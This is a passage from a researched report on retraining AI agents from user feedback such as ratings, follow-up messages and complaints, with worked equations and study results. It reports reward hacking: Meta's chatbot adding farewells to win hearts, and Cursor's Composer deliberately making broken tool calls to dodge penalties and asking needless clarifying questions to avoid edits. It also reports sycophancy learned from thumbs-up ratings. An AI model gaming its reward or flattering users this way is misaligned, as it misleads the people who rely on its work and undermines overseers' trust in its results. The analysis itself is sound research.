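loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( p(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x) ) ] )
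```

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and p_ref is the probability the reference model gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model drifts from the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It can't be computed from a thumbs-down alone, which supplies a rejected answer but no preferred one.

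Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Each example is one question, one answer and a label of good or bad:

```
r  = log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) )
z0 = how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall

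good answer:  v = λ_D × σ( β × (r − z0) )    loss = λ_D − v
bad answer:   v = λ_U × σ( β × (z0 − r) )    loss = λ_U − v
```

Training minimises the average loss. r measures how much more likely this answer has become, and the reference point z0 is the average of r over answers the model might give (the KL divergence).

Suppose β is 0.1 and both weights, λ_D and λ_U, are 1. Before training, r and z0 are 0, so every example has a loss of 0.5. Training then makes an approved answer 20 times as likely, which gives r = 3. If z0 has risen only to 1, the loss falls to 0.45. But if the model has changed so much overall that z0 is also 3, the loss is still 0.5. A general shift therefore doesn't lower the loss, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved answers.

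Calculating z0 exactly would mean generating many new answers, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each question in a small batch with the answer to another question, averages log(p/p_ref) over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. The real pairs would give a poor estimate because people often chose those answers for being especially good or bad.

The two weights correct for an imbalance between praise and complaints. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D × (number of good examples) between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U × (number of bad examples). With 200 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, a developer could leave λ_U at 1 and set λ_D between 5 and 7.5. The researchers suggest giving the bad examples more total weight when avoiding harm matters most. That could suit analytics, where the harm from one wrong revenue figure can outweigh the benefit of several good charts.

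In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral-7B on one answer per question, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers above the dataset's own target answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% after DPO training on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the test shows only that KTO can roughly match DPO. They took their labels from a preference dataset, not from users' clicks. They expect DPO to work better on pairs with little noise or contradiction.

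In KTO, an example has almost no effect on training once r is very far from z0, because σ is almost flat there. This is useful if the rating was a mis-click, but it can also suppress a correct rating that contradicts most of the others. If 50 users approve of 33 million and only the finance manager approves of 38 million, training may make 38 million so unlikely that her rating has almost no further effect. When preferences conflict, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice, but a company's fiscal calendar shouldn't be decided by majority.

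### Meta's reward model for hearts

Han and colleagues also collected single ratings, in the form of heart reactions to Meta's chatbot, but used them to train a reward model. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with users returning. A 10-percentage-point higher share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user was still active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

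The reward model takes up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimates the probability that the latest reply will get a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies got one, so Han and colleagues oversampled those replies to make up a tenth of the training data. On later conversations, the model scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

They also tested how much the lack of pairs matters by keeping one answer from each pair in a public dataset, labelling it good or bad, and training a reward model on the result. This model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. Single ratings can therefore work if there are enough of them.

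Before training the chatbot, Han and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted what real users would do. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, which is strong evidence that the reward model could rank ordinary versions by how many hearts they would get. However, none of those versions had been trained on the score, and a measure can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

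During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. A penalty limited drift from the original model. Separate reward models scored helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Han and colleagues then compared three weights for hearts in a live test with at least a million prompts per version.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
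|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even with a million prompts per version, the smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. Helpfulness fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

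The increase in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. People often used hearts to say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Training on hearts encouraged farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", whether or not the user wanted to leave. The version with the highest heart weight kept saying goodbye to a user who repeatedly typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they didn't test this.

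The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which is a more serious problem for analytics. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. A similar model trained on an analytics tool's ratings might score a wrong answer of 33 million with a cheerful explanation higher than the correct answer of 38 million with no explanation.

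Meta's later work on a different product relied less on user reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's messaging apps. Preferences from trained annotators supplied the main reward. The team also trained models to predict user reactions but found them unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

- Users tended to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
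- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Training on this encouraged sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after an update to GPT-4o.
- The ratio of praise to complaints differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could score well just by recognising the use.
- The models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

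A rising reward can be a warning, as it was with version 12. On user conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time, and in the live test a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep the preference rate on user conversations below 65%. They use predicted reactions only to help select example answers for the model to imitate. Their goal was engagement, not accuracy, so even their successful versions are weak evidence about how well this training would work for factual tasks.

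### Learning from the next message

A rating covers a whole answer, but a follow-up message can show which words were wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would have done with more information, in this case the user's next message.

In their example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user then objects, "I said YES or NO only." The software adds the objection to the original prompt and recalculates how likely the model would be to write each token of its old reply. For token i, the training signal is:

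```
A_i = log p(token i | conversation, follow-up, earlier tokens)
    − log p(token i | conversation, earlier tokens)
```

Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.8 without the objection and 0.05 with it. Its signal is log(0.05/0.8) = −2.8, so training makes the comma less likely there. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal would be +0.05 and training would barely change it. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) The method needs no ratings, no reward model and no second answer. It doesn't need another model to decide whether a message is feedback, because an unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities. In one case, a user asked for an email and then for the product of two numbers, and the signals were close to zero.

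In analytics, the follow-up "our last quarter was August to October" should give a strongly negative signal to the dates in the old query and almost no signal to the revenue column, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole answer. But the model might learn only those dates and not the rule for working out the company's quarters, which is also the problem with a saved query that has the months typed in.

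Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 real chatbot conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. They removed the conversations with no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 chatbot replies that were followed by another message. The table shows two models' scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
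| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

Two Olmo3 models mostly improved slightly. The only clear decline was in the smaller Qwen model's score for maths and coding, the category closest to writing database queries. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead of selected ones, its maths and coding score also fell, from 14.0 to 13.4. The method therefore seems good at teaching models to follow instructions, but the results give little reason to expect better SQL. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish sincere corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe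 behaviour.

The form of the feedback matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with either a complete reference solution or a critique as extra information. The critique repeated the model's correct steps word for word and changed only the faulty ones. The model answered 35.8% of test problems correctly after training with critiques and 30.6% after training with reference solutions. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 30 test problems, but the token signals suggest a reason for it. Reference solutions used different wording and steps from the model's, so they penalised tokens throughout its work, even where it was correct. Critiques penalised mainly the tokens around the mistake.

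A user who pastes in a rewritten query could cause the same problem. Her query might change the table abbreviations and the order of clauses as well as the dates, and training would discourage all of the original choices. An interface that lets her edit only the dates in the agent's own query would give a cleaner signal.

### Using complaints as rejected answers

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains on complaints because users complain more often than they praise. In the dataset it used, GPT-4 labeled about 12% of conversations as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. DRIFT turns each complaint into a pair of answers for DPO. The rejected answer is the one the user complained about. The current model writes the preferred answer after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of training, the updated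 model writes new preferred answers and the process repeats.

Before this, the researchers trained each model on 491 cases in which a revised answer had satisfied a dissatisfied user. After two rounds with the full set of complaints, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult user requests, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. A competing method, SPIN, used the answers that had satisfied users as its preferred examples. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 20.6% after two rounds on a smaller set.

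The comparison doesn't prove that complaints are better data than praise, because the satisfying answers came from older chatbots and SPIN was training a newer model to imitate them. Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score similarly fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it to copy the old chatbot answers in their data. An analytics team that saves every answer with a thumbs-up as a training example could have the same problem after upgrading its model.

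DRIFT's weakness is that nobody checks the new answer. If the user wrote "our last quarter was August to October", the model would probably produce 38 million. If she wrote only "that's not right", the model might produce 32 million, and DRIFT would train it to prefer that to 33 million. Self-distillation avoids inventing a preferred answer, but the model would learn little from such a vague message.

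### Why data from the current model matters

Cursor's first product to train continually on user reactions was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its users accept or reject suggestions as part of their work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

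0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If total use was the same, that means about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. An analytics team could use the same arithmetic to decide when an agent should answer and when it should report that it can't, but only if the team could tell whether each answer was right.

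Tab's training makes actions that received a high reward more likely and those that received a low reward less likely. This calculation is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so reactions to earlier versions become outdated after each update. Suppose an updated analytics agent stops using July to September for "last quarter" but starts leaving out refunds. Old complaints about dates won't reveal the new mistake, and training on them again may make the model overcorrect. Cursor therefore releases each new version of Tab and collects users' reactions to it within two hours.

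Nie and colleagues measured the benefit of recent data at Meta. They trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth. Older data can still help. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved their models with conversations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced, and DPO and KTO can also use stored answers. But old data becomes less useful as training moves the model away from the behaviour that users reacted to.

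### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor later applied this approach to Composer, its coding agent. In each cycle, the software collects interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The new version must pass a set of coding tests before release. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups from users fell by 3.13%, and responses took 10.3% less time. They don't give sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how precise these modest gains are.

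Two faults in the reward led to reward hacking, and one involved broken tool calls. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes produces a call that doesn't work. At first, Cursor discarded these cases from the training data, so Composer could avoid the penalty for failing a difficult task by making a broken call. It began to do this deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

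Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. At Meta, by contrast, the models that predicted thumbs-up discouraged clarifying questions. Small details of how the reward treats questions can affect whether training produces too many or too few.

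Analytics teams could easily make the same mistakes. If a team trains only on queries that ran, the training never penalizes broken ones. If only numerical answers can be penalized, the agent may ask "Which quarter do you mean?" even after the user has given the dates.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done. This argument is good for code, which often fails visibly, but much weaker for revenue figures, since 33 million looks as plausible as 38 million to most people who ask.

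### Structured feedback from trained staff

Airbnb tested a different approach, in which the users were also careful reviewers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, gave 40 customer-support employees an AI system that found relevant documents and suggested two replies to each customer. While handling more than 5,000 cases, the employees gave four kinds of feedback:

- which reply they preferred, and by how much;
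- whether they used it, and why;
- which of the retrieved documents were relevant;
- what information was missing.

This feedback trained three models separately: one that searches for documents, one that ranks them and one that writes replies. If the right policy was missing from the results, the search model could learn from that without affecting how the system wrote replies. Retraining took weeks, compared with three months under the old process, in which people labelled stored conversations.

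| Measure | Before | Trained on stored conversations | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources that people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

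Employees also used the suggested replies 4.5% more often. Training on live feedback gave better results than training on the old labels on every measure, but the test cases also came from the live system, which probably favoured models trained on similar cases. Correctness improved by only 1.4 percentage points over the old process.

Asking people which replies they used, as well as which they preferred, proved valuable. In a separate test, training on strong preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred replies that employees had used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. In analytics, the equivalent would be to train on an answer only if an analyst preferred it and put it in a report she was responsible for.

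They also had a language model remove examples that ignored the prompt or contradicted what the employee had actually sent. This filter discarded 34.5% of the examples for training the model that writes replies. The system found 70.8% of relevant documents with the filter and 67.0% without it. Even trained staff evidently produce many labels that are better left out. Training on a mix of old and new examples, rather than new ones alone, improved the precision of document ranking by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones.

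Each of the four steps in giving this feedback took a median of between one and two minutes, or roughly six minutes a case. At 11 cases a day, that adds up to about an hour per employee, although Zhao and colleagues report that participants stayed about as productive as their coworkers. The researchers recommend recording missing information immediately, because reviewers agreed with those labels 76.5% of the time when employees added them during the case and 63.9% when they added them later. The other steps can wait until after the reply. The pilot was short, so it doesn't show whether people would stay careful for a year.

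### When retraining would beat editing the context

Suppose an analytics agent answers 5,000 questions a month in 2,000 conversations. The table estimates how long it would need to collect as much data as these projects used.

| Project | Data used | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 cases with structured feedback | About four months, if five analysts each review 11 answers every working day |
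| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 14,000 conversations with follow-ups | 14 months, if half of conversations have one |
| Wang and colleagues | About 10,500 conversations with dissatisfaction | Over three and a half years, if 12% contain it |
| Han and colleagues | 100,000 hearts | Over 270 years, if users rate 0.6% of answers and every rating is positive |

A narrower task may need less data, so these are only rough guides. Even so, a single company should probably ask a few analysts for structured feedback instead of training on thumbs ratings. It would also need enough test questions to detect an improvement, since live ratings would be far too rare to show one.

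A large volume of feedback isn't enough if the labels drawn from it are wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models attempt 30 tasks a day with simulated users and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed successful. In a shopping task, where the user knew whether the purchase was right, one method of interpreting reactions counted polite resignation as approval, and three of five models collapsed. A stricter method used only clear verdicts. For two weeks, it kept four of five models close to those trained on the true outcomes, but they then declined because they had too few examples to learn from.

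In a customer-service task, the customer couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the database. The software read customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to end with worse results (a correlation of −0.81). The models were much smaller than those in commercial analytics agents, so the speed of the decline may not apply to them. But like that customer, the person who thanks an agent for the incorrect figure of 33 million can't see the mistake.

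An analytics team therefore needs outcomes it can check without relying on the user's reaction. *Step-KTO* (2025) does this in mathematics. Software labels each answer good or bad by comparing it with the known solution, and a version of KTO then trains the model on those labels. A company could do the same with questions whose answers its finance team has confirmed, such as revenue in closed accounting periods. The software should run each query on several dates and on data with known results, since a query that covers the wrong months can still produce the right total by chance. Questions such as "Why did revenue fall?" have no single correct result, so an expert would have to check the reasoning.

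A curator also needs those checked answers to improve the context, but far fewer of them than retraining requires. Retraining is worth trying only after the best available instructions, definitions and examples have failed on the same test questions. Thumbtack's problem, an agent that skips the prescribed table, would be a good candidate. If that still happens with a clear instruction and a stronger model, and the team has a few thousand checked examples, training could make the agent follow the instruction more reliably. The retrained model would then have to beat the old model, given the improved context, on questions that neither had seen.

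A vendor with many customers could collect enough feedback sooner, if they let it use their data. It could train the model in general habits, such as stating the dates beside every total, and provide each company's fiscal calendar in the context.

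## How reliable is user feedback as evidence that an answer was right?

A specific complaint, such as "our last quarter ended in October", is usually worth checking. An approval rate is a poor measure of how often an agent is right, for four separate reasons:

- Few people respond. When an agent gets only a few dozen ratings, chance alone can move the approval rate by ten points.
- The people who respond may be unrepresentative. Annoyed users may click more readily than satisfied ones, for example.
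- Users often can't see the error. Someone who believes that revenue was 33 million can sincerely approve of that answer.
- Software or a curator may misread the reaction, for instance by taking "thanks for trying" as praise.

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of chance but leaves the other three problems as they were.

### What 56 clicks reveal about 1,000 answers

Suppose an analytics agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. Users notice the errors in 120 of the 300 wrong answers and are satisfied with the other 880 answers. They click thumbs-up on 5% of the answers that satisfy them and thumbs-down on 10% of the answers that don't.

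| | Answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 35 | 0 | 665 |
| Wrong, but the user didn't notice | 180 | 9 | 0 | 171 |
| Wrong, and the user noticed | 120 | 0 | 12 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 44 | 12 | 944 |

Users approve 44 of the 56 answers they rate, or 79%, although only 70% of all answers are right. Nine of the approvals are for wrong answers. Another 279 wrong answers get no rating, so a curator who works only from complaints would see 12 of the 300 errors.

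With 56 clicks, the margin of error on the 79% is about 11 points either way. Ten times as many clicks would reduce it to about three points, but the estimate would still centre on 79%. The real margin is probably wider, because one conversation can produce several ratings. In the study of Google's coding assistant by Nam and colleagues, about 200 ratings came from 120 conversations.

Small changes in users' behaviour can raise or lower approval substantially while accuracy stays at 70%. If 30% of dissatisfied users clicked instead of 10%, there would be 36 complaints and approval would fall to 55%. If the agent started adding tidy explanations and users then noticed only 60 of the errors, there would be 47 approvals and six complaints, and approval would rise to 89%.

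### Who responds

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, notes that users choose whether to click thumbs up or down, and may be more likely to do so when an answer is especially good or bad. It therefore advises against comparing rates from rated conversations with rates from ordinary traffic, though it treats trends within rated conversations as informative. That is reasonable as long as users' habits stay the same, but in the example above, approval rose by ten points only because users had become worse at noticing errors.

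Dissatisfied users seem to speak up more than satisfied ones. Nam and colleagues classified about 0.2% of developers' messages as extremely negative and 0.03% as extremely positive, a ratio of roughly seven to one. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were good, while the true share was estimated at 83%. The 83% estimate seems to come from an earlier version of their own correction method, not from checking the answers, so it shows how large the gap could be, but doesn't establish that it was that large.

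### Why analytics is a hard case

A query can run normally and still return a plausible wrong number, as with the 33 million. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tests for this problem with 400 questions about two invented companies, an online shop and a software business. Roughly half of the questions have no correct query. Some of these have two reasonable meanings, so the agent should ask which one the user wants. For example, "revenue last quarter" would be ambiguous at a company that uses two calendars and has no rule for choosing between them. Others can't be answered from the data or call for a forbidden action, such as changing a record, so the agent should decline.

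Lee's main measure, the Business Truth Rate, is the share of all questions that the agent handles properly, whether with the right number, a clarifying question or a refusal. The False Success Rate is the share of the agent's answers that are wrong or that it shouldn't have given. Lee compared QueryProof, an agent built on a small model, with a larger model prompted directly. QueryProof uses fixed rules and a semantic layer to decide whether to answer, ask or decline, and it checks each result before returning it. The final test had 80 questions.

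| | QueryProof (7 billion parameters) | Larger model (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Business Truth Rate | 54% | 30% |
| False Success Rate | 35% | 75% |
| Standard questions handled properly | 50% | 50% |
| Ambiguous questions handled properly | 25% | 0% |
| Unanswerable questions handled properly | 44% | 0% |
| Questions involving a renamed or retired column handled properly | 100% | 0% |

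The two systems tied on standard questions. The larger model did badly because it answered questions when it should have asked for clarification or declined, and users would find those errors especially hard to spot. Someone who doesn't know the company has two definitions of revenue can't tell that the agent has picked one of them.

Automatic checks caught some errors but not all. QueryProof's checks accepted all 140 queries Lee knew to be correct. But in two earlier rounds of testing, some answers that passed the checks were wrong: 14 of 86 in one round and 8 of 24 in the other. In the final test, QueryProof gave no wrong numbers to answerable questions, but 13 of its 37 answers were to questions it should have clarified or declined.

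The larger model had no access to the rules or the semantic layer, so these results don't show that small models are better. The size of QueryProof's advantage is also uncertain. The 80 questions came from only ten templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the range of plausible differences included zero. Lee also designed the data, the questions and the agent alone, and found phrases in the agent that could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them before the final run, which reduced the problem but couldn't eliminate it. So many of the questions are deliberate traps that the 75% error rate doesn't represent everyday use. The study does show that an agent can produce valid queries and still often mislead people.

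No users took part in Lee's test, but other experiments indicate how people react to plausible errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so they don't conclude that people generally prefer wrong answers. Something similar could happen in analytics, because users and automatic checks catch the obvious errors and leave the plausible ones.

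Showing users the generated SQL helps only some of them check an answer. According to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), earlier studies found that users struggle to find and repair errors in generated SQL, especially in complex queries. Most participants in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found step-by-step explanations useful for identifying the wrong part of a query, but half didn't find them useful for repairing it. An interface with such explanations might therefore collect more reliable complaints, but users' corrections may still be unreliable.

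A better interface can also help users correct mistakes. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), participants could edit a plain-language description of each step. They got 86% of their completed tasks right, compared with 57% and 68% for people using two earlier tools. But users can spot the fiscal-quarter mistake in a step that reads "add up orders from July to September" only if they know the company's calendar.

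Ratings also depend on how a survey words its options. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* reports that 95% of surveyed users of LinkedIn's data chatbot rated its queries "Passes" or better, while experts gave only 53% of its test answers a 4 or 5 out of 5. "Passes" includes queries that need some modification, so the gap doesn't show that users missed many errors. Only 39% of users chose the top two ratings, which allow minor changes at most and are closer to the experts' 4 and 5. On that comparison, users were stricter than the experts. But the two groups judged different questions, so the figures are weak evidence that either group was stricter.

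Other evidence does suggest that users rate leniently. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people who had just used a chatbot gave it much higher explicit ratings than their interview answers implied, and the ratings correlated only weakly with those answers.

### The dispute over feedback in conversations

Researchers disagree about how useful follow-up messages are for improving a model. Liu and colleagues found reasons to distrust praise in two collections of chatbot logs. In both, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and users tended to praise the model when it complied with an inappropriate request. In the collection from a site where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were also the worst written, and many tried to bypass the model's safety rules.

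In the other collection, where people used a chatbot for everyday tasks, praise was most common after the best-written requests. The meaning of praise therefore depends on who is using the tool and why. Employees are unlikely to spend much time attacking their company's analytics agent, but a manager might well thank it for showing her salary figures she isn't supposed to see.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests that had led to a complaint, once with the complaint included and once with only the original request. They trained two small models on each set of answers and had GPT-4 score the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the results for the everyday-task collection.

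| Model and test | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. An analytics agent that guesses this way might switch to fiscal quarters even after a user has typed calendar dates. Training on praise and complaints with KTO improved Mistral's scores but lowered Vicuna's on the harder test.

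Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback is much more useful than such results suggest, and that the usual way of measuring improvement hides its value. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model resolved the complaint 70% of the time without seeing it and 89% after reading it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

An LLM judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In cases where only the revision based on feedback had resolved the problem, the judge should always have preferred it, but did so only 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Otherwise, it preferred the other revision or declared a tie.

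This is partly because the judge gave too much weight to tone and formatting. When two answers were identical except for a planted error, it chose the correct one at least 96% of the time, but two full revisions differ in many other ways. LLM judges also tended to miss errors that a similar model couldn't fix by itself. When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on problems it could solve unaided, but 72% of the time on problems for which it had needed feedback. Similarly, a judge that doesn't know the company's fiscal calendar would have no reason to prefer 38 million to 33 million.

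Two other results support this account. In Liu and colleagues' study, a reward model compared answers written with and without the user's complaint. It preferred those written with the complaint 48% of the time when the complaint was in its input, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), LLM judges detected planted factual errors less reliably than methods that split an answer into separate statements and check each one.

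However, the repair rates for real conversations are less reliable than they look. A language model judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its agreement with human reviewers was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure also favours feedback, because a revision counts as a repair if it did what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions was written with that information. If a user wrongly insisted on 33 million, an agent that gave in would count as having repaired its answer.

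The planted errors are therefore better evidence. Feedback raised repair rates for these errors too, and the judge chose the repaired answer only 55% of the time for the larger model, but 81% of the time for the smaller one.

The test on real conversations also used only the 47.9% of complaints that a language model judged would apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

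The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether a complaint helps to fix the answer it concerns, while Liu and colleagues measured whether training on complaints improves answers to other questions. Biased judges may have hidden some of the benefit of that training, but they seem unlikely to account for a 20-point drop on WildBench. An analytics team can therefore treat a complaint as good evidence about the answer it concerns, but as much weaker evidence about how to retrain a model.

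### What happened when models trained on reactions every night

In Kongsilp's experiments, small models trained each night on the day's seemingly successful attempts. The 127 simulations, some a year long, differed mainly in how the software chose those attempts.

In the shopping simulations, a model searched an online shop and bought what a simulated user had asked for. The table shows average scores out of 100 on unseen tasks after 14 days. The models scored about 13 at the start. "Plain" users reacted directly to the result, while "realistic" users could also be vague or politely give up.

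| What decided which attempts to learn from | Users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | Plain | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the user | Plain | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | Plain | 14 |
| A separate reader of reactions, version 1 | Plain | 40 |
| A separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 23 |
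| A separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45 |

Models that judged their own work improved at first, reaching an average of 55 by day 7, but then lost most of the gain, even when they received the user's reaction before judging. In the year-long simulations, the models that received it ended at 5, while one that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

The separate reader was another small model that saw the user's request and reaction but not the result. Version 2 was the method that mistook polite resignation for approval. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five models collapsed. Each had learned from one to three such cases on its first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

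Version 3, the stricter method that used only clear verdicts, misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for version 2. The scores of its four surviving models fell from between 53 and 60 on day 14 to between 9 and 22 by day 60. These models learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for models that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

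In the customer-service simulation, 80% of the selected attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models tested fell from completing 25% of airline tasks to 2%. With true outcomes instead of customer feedback, it reached 35%, but its overall score still fell from 23% to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of its training examples were airline tasks. Even accurate feedback may make an agent worse if it comes mostly from one kind of task.

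The shopping models mostly learned just to complete a purchase, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills. Kongsilp also warns that the link between failures in the training examples and worse final results is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping models that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

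### Remedies and their limits

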